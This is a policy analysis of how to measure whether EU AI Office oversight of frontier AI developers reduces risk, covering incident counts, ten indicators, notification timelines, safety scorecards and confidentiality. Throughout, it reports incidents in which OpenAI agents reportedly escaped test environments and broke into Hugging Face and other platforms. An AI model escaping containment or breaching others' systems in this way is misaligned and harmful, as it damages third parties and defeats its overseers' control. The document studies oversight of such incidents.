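The AI Office can act without changing a developer's conduct, and a developer can change its conduct without reducing risk. For example, the AI Office might ask a developer how it isolates its test environments, and the developer might send a forty-page reply and change nothing. If the developer cuts those environments off from the internet, its conduct has changed, but the risk stays the same if an agent can still get out through a supplier's server. The AI Office could also have an effect without any visible activity if a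 company improves its tests because it expects to be questioned.

### Why counting incidents is not enough

The obvious measure is the number of serious incidents each year, but the numbers are too small. Imagine that four serious incidents would happen in an average year without oversight, and that oversight halves this. A year with only two incidents would look like a success, but luck alone would often produce one. With the standard formula for rare, independent events, the chance of two or fewer when the average is four is:

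e^−4 × (1 + 4 + 8) ≈ 24%

After four years, eight incidents instead of the expected 16 would be much better evidence, since a result that good would happen by luck only about 2% of the time. But the calculation assumes a constant underlying rate, and the models would be very different by then. Counting incidents is also useless for a catastrophe that might happen once in a century.

Better reporting also raises the count of known incidents. If 20 incidents happen in a year and 30% become known, the public hears of six. If oversight cuts the total to 15 but 60% become known, the public hears of nine and may conclude that things are getting worse.

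Even the raw counts are unreliable, because one incident can be counted several times. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents with summaries written by AI. At least three of its entries stem from the Hugging Face break-in. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) says that nobody stole customer data. A week later, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) added four more platforms and mentioned "data exfiltration". The OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) is mainly about OpenAI's response.

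Near misses would provide more data, because they are more common than accidents. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that the AI Act never mentions them but the Code does three times. Under the Code, for instance, a company must reassess its safety framework if near misses suggest that its risks are no longer acceptable. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (November 2026), the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers also called for learning from near misses.

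### Ten indicators

The table gives ten possible indicators, with public values as of 6 December 2026.

| Indicator and definition | What it measures | Data source | Latest public value | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early knowledge: share of serious incidents the AI Office learns of before the public | Conduct | Dates of reports and of first publication | Probably 25% to 75% of four known incidents | It leaves out incidents that nobody has discovered |
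| Days to notification: time from a developer learning of an incident to its report | Conduct | Incident reports | Not public, but probably 10 at most for Hugging Face | A fast report may contain very little |
| Independent evaluations: models that the AI Office or its experts have finished testing | Activity | AI Office | None announced | Ten shallow tests look better than one thorough test |
| Claims checked: share of companies' safety claims that an outsider has reproduced or audited | Activity | Model Reports and AI Office files | Not public | Evaluators may check the easiest claims first |
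| Changes after an intervention: documented changes within six months of a step by the AI Office | Conduct | Company documents, Commission decisions | None confirmed by the Commission | The company may have planned the change anyway |
| Repeat incidents: similar incidents at the same developer after the AI Office asked about the first | Risk | Incident reports, victims, researchers | Not public | Better detection can look like a relapse |
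| Near misses: harmless escapes and escape attempts per million hours of agent testing | Risk | Company logs | Not public | Companies can define an attempt narrowly |
| Strength of safeguards: hours that skilled testers need to get dangerous help from a model | Risk | The same test, repeated on each new model | Not public | Testers get better too, and the test covers only misuse |
| Coverage: share of frontier developers that have signed the Code's safety chapter | Activity | List of signatories | 5 of 9 (Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, but not Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta or Moonshot) | A signature is not an inspection |
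| Time to decision: days from the first formal request to a formal decision | Activity | Commission announcements | No decision 104 days after the first requests | A hasty decision scores well, and open cases do not count |

The activity figures are the easiest to publish but the least informative about risk. The share of claims checked and the strength of safeguards would probably be the most useful measures, because both can be assessed before an accident happens. Documented changes matter too, because a regulator that only collects reports may prevent little harm, even if it learns a lot. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) notes that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standardised corrective action.

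Any of these numbers would become less reliable if it were used as a target. If the European Parliament judged the AI Office by how many evaluations it completed, the office would have a reason to pick models that are quick to test.

### Days to notification, worked through

The dates of the Hugging Face break-in are the best documented. According to Axios, the agent attacked over a weekend, probably 11 and 12 July, since Hugging Face announced the attack on Thursday 16 July. OpenAI named its models on Tuesday 21 July, and the Commission officials Foo quotes said they knew before the public did. The notification therefore probably came within ten days of the break-in.

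The Code's five-day limit instead starts when the company learns of its model's involvement. If OpenAI found out from Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July and reported on 20 July, it took four days and met the limit. If its own monitoring had detected this on 12 July, the same report would have been three days late. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the limit without knowing both when it learned of the involvement and when it reported.

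The RubyGems incident is harder to assess. It took place in May. As of 18 September, at least 110 days later, the AI Office knew of the case but OpenAI had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said its agents had used the library for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw, so it may believe the reporting period never began.

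An average based only on filed reports would leave out RubyGems and make OpenAI look faster. The AI Office should publish the number of known but unreported incidents next to the average. Otherwise, companies could improve their score by not reporting difficult cases.

It can be hard to establish even whether a report exists. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had a report on the German wiki, but 11 days later Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported that incident. The Commission is more likely to be right, because it would have received the report.

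The same four incidents explain the table's wide range for early knowledge. The Anthropic incident counts as early if the officials' account is right. The Hugging Face incident counts only if "public" refers to OpenAI's announcement rather than the victim's. The wiki incident counts only if OpenAI's undated report arrived before the researchers published, and the RubyGems incident almost certainly does not count.

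The definition of a serious incident adds to the uncertainty. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If they are not, a developer could report every incident the law covers and still leave the AI Office unaware of dangerous ones.

### Who deserves the credit?

When a developer improves, the AI Act is only one possible cause. Companies began publishing safety policies voluntarily in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), almost two years before the Act's duties for models began. They also have customers who want reliable products, and reputations to protect.

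The Code borrowed from what companies already did. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, compared a draft of the Code with companies' documents. It found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the safety measures. It does not claim that those companies complied, but it suggests that following the Code often requires little change. In those cases, a binding rule mainly helps by stopping companies from dropping a good practice later, and that effect is even harder to observe than an improvement.

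American rules also overlap with the EU's. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, explain to laboratory staff that California and the EU both regulate incident reporting, model evaluation, risk management and whistleblower protection. A developer that improves its incident reporting may be trying to satisfy both. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, OpenAI also mentions its work with the American and British government institutes that test AI models.

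Release delays are an especially misleading sign that EU oversight is working. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that GPT-5.6 came out late because the US government had asked OpenAI to wait. President Trump had ordered federal reviews in June of the most powerful systems, shortly before the EU's enforcement powers began. Someone counting delayed releases that summer could easily attribute this one to the EU.

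It is also unclear whether oversight influenced OpenAI's response to the break-in. The company halted development and testing of its advanced models for two weeks and tightened its monitoring, according to the OECD entry of 19 August. The AI Office sent its first formal requests five days after that entry, so they cannot have caused the pause. The prospect of fines might have contributed, but OpenAI had plenty of other reasons to pause after its agents broke into another firm's systems.

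The most promising case so far is incident reporting. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025) found no information about an incident-reporting framework at OpenAI. Euractiv reports that the company announced one on 16 September 2026 and disclosed further cases of misbehaving models. The announcement came nine days after the Commission said that incident reports were more than a formality, but also five days after the RubyGems revelations and just after a weekend on which the heads of several leading laboratories had agreed to do more on safety. The Commission's pressure probably helped, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

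Better evidence would be a change that only EU law explains. For example, if a company started keeping the random test samples required by the Code, and did so just before its first Model Report, the Code would be the obvious cause. Internal emails or testimony from staff could also settle the question, and the AI Office can ask for both.

### Existing scores for companies

No public study scores how well companies comply with the Code. The two closest attempts grade companies' published safety frameworks or wider safety practices.

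*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, scores the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One criterion is whether the company defines the maximum risk it is willing to accept.

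Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, while Cohere came last at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers deliberately chose a standard above current practice, so these low scores don't mean that companies meet only a fifth of the Code's requirements. A more realistic benchmark may be 54%, the score a company would get by copying the best commitment any competitor had made on each criterion. The AI Office could use a list of these best commitments to ask a company why it doesn't do what its rivals already promise.

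The study assesses only what companies promise to do. A company can score well for defining a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to be useful. It can also break its promises. The researchers note, for example, that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check the scores.

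The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. The grades work like American university marks, with 4.0 for an A and 0 for an F:

| Company | Score | Grade | Change since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | None |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Down from C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | None |
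| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Up from D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Down from D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | None |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | Down from D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | Down from D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded before |

The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, and one of its graders, Stuart Russell, signed the November open letter calling for full enforcement of the Act. The grades may still be right, but outsiders cannot see how far the panel disagreed because the institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential. The experts also had to assume that companies' official reports were true.

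Neither study directly tests whether companies follow the Code, although reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) judged that companies' practices fell short of the Code's standards. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly above Google DeepMind because Meta's written commitments were more explicit, while the index puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Both sets of scores predate August 2026, so they are most useful as a baseline. Repeating both studies in 2027 with the same methods would at least show whether companies' published practices had improved.

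### Comparisons that could help

The simplest approach is to compare companies' practices before and after the start of enforcement in August 2026, but the duties began a year earlier, and companies also acted in anticipation of enforcement. OpenAI, for example, offered the EU access to its cybersecurity model in May. A study that measured changes only from August would treat this improvement as unrelated to enforcement.

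The year of duties without fines offers modest evidence that duties alone achieved little. Between the two editions of the index, four of the eight companies graded both times got worse and only Meta improved. The Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. The comparison between editions is imperfect because the institute added two indicators and a new expert.

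The five graded companies that signed the Code's safety chapter average 1.59, against 0.89 for the non-signatories Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. But the companies that signed may have been more careful to begin with, and signing the Code is itself one of the 37 indicators. The pattern also doesn't hold for every company. Mistral signed the whole Code and scored lowest, while Meta refused to sign and scored higher than both Mistral and xAI.

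Another comparison is between a developer's newer models and those it released before August 2025, which have a grace period before they must comply. If the newer models have much better documentation and testing, the Act may be the reason, although companies put more effort into new models anyway.

Researchers could make the strongest comparison if the AI Office chose some models for thorough evaluation by lottery. They could then compare what happened to those models with what happened to the rest. With so few developers, the results would be uncertain for years. The office could not sensibly leave the evaluation of an obviously dangerous model to chance, but it could use a lottery for routine checks.

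### The Commission's own reviews

Article 112 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to review the law on a fixed schedule. The reviews most relevant to frontier AI are these:

| Deadline | What the Commission must examine |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2028 | Whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and whether the EU should strengthen it |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | Whether changes to the Act would make supervision and governance more effective |
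| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The Act as a whole, including how enforcement is organised and whether a separate EU agency is needed |
| 2 August 2031 | How enforcement has worked in the first years |

None of these reviews expressly covers whether the most capable models have become less dangerous. The Act requires the Commission to pay particular attention to the resources of national authorities and the fines that member states impose, but it doesn't list the Commission's own fines on model providers. The Commission could still include those fines, and would have to if the review were to be serious.

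When the Commission reviews the Act under Article 112, it will also be judging its own work. It has an interest in finding that its AI Office performed well, although it might welcome a finding that the office needs more money. An outside auditor would be more credible. The European Court of Auditors can examine whether EU bodies spend their money effectively, and it does not need to wait for the Commission's review.

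The first deadline is in 2028, two years after enforcement began. If the AI Office moves at the pace of the EU's other digital cases, it may have completed only one or two cases by then. To report anything about risk at that point, the Commission would have to start collecting figures on models' safeguards now, because nobody can reconstruct how strong a model's safeguards were after its developer has retired it.

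### What confidentiality keeps from the public

Four of the ten indicators have no publicly available value, largely because the evidence is in the files of companies or the AI Office. Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, and everyone else who helps to apply the law, to protect trade secrets, source code, national security and the conduct of investigations. Article 55 extends this protection to the information that providers of the most capable models hand over.

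Some of this secrecy is necessary. A detailed report on how a model helped testers design a toxin could help somebody make one, and a description of how a company guards its weights would help thieves steal them. Companies will also be franker about their failures if competitors cannot read their answers.

Secrecy makes good and bad safety practice hard to tell apart. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it struggles to distinguish a company with poor safety from one that merely discloses little, and that it cannot assess how well companies protect their models' weights. Researchers and journalists can request documents under the EU's access law, but the Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

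People bound by confidentiality could see more than the public does and report their overall judgement. The Scientific Panel could do this, and so might the Advisory Forum, a body in which business and civil society groups advise the Commission. According to Uuk, the AI Office updated the forum on its enforcement work in November. But an update is much less than access to the office's files, so for now the forum depends on what the office chooses to share.

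The Commission could also publish aggregate figures that reveal no secrets, such as the number of incident reports it received each year, the median time to notification and the number of claims it checked. The replies from OpenAI and Anthropic to its questions about containment breaches should give it a count of breaches that no outsider can obtain. If it published only the two companies' combined total, each could subtract its own number to find the other's. Waiting a year or adding more developers to the total would reduce this problem.
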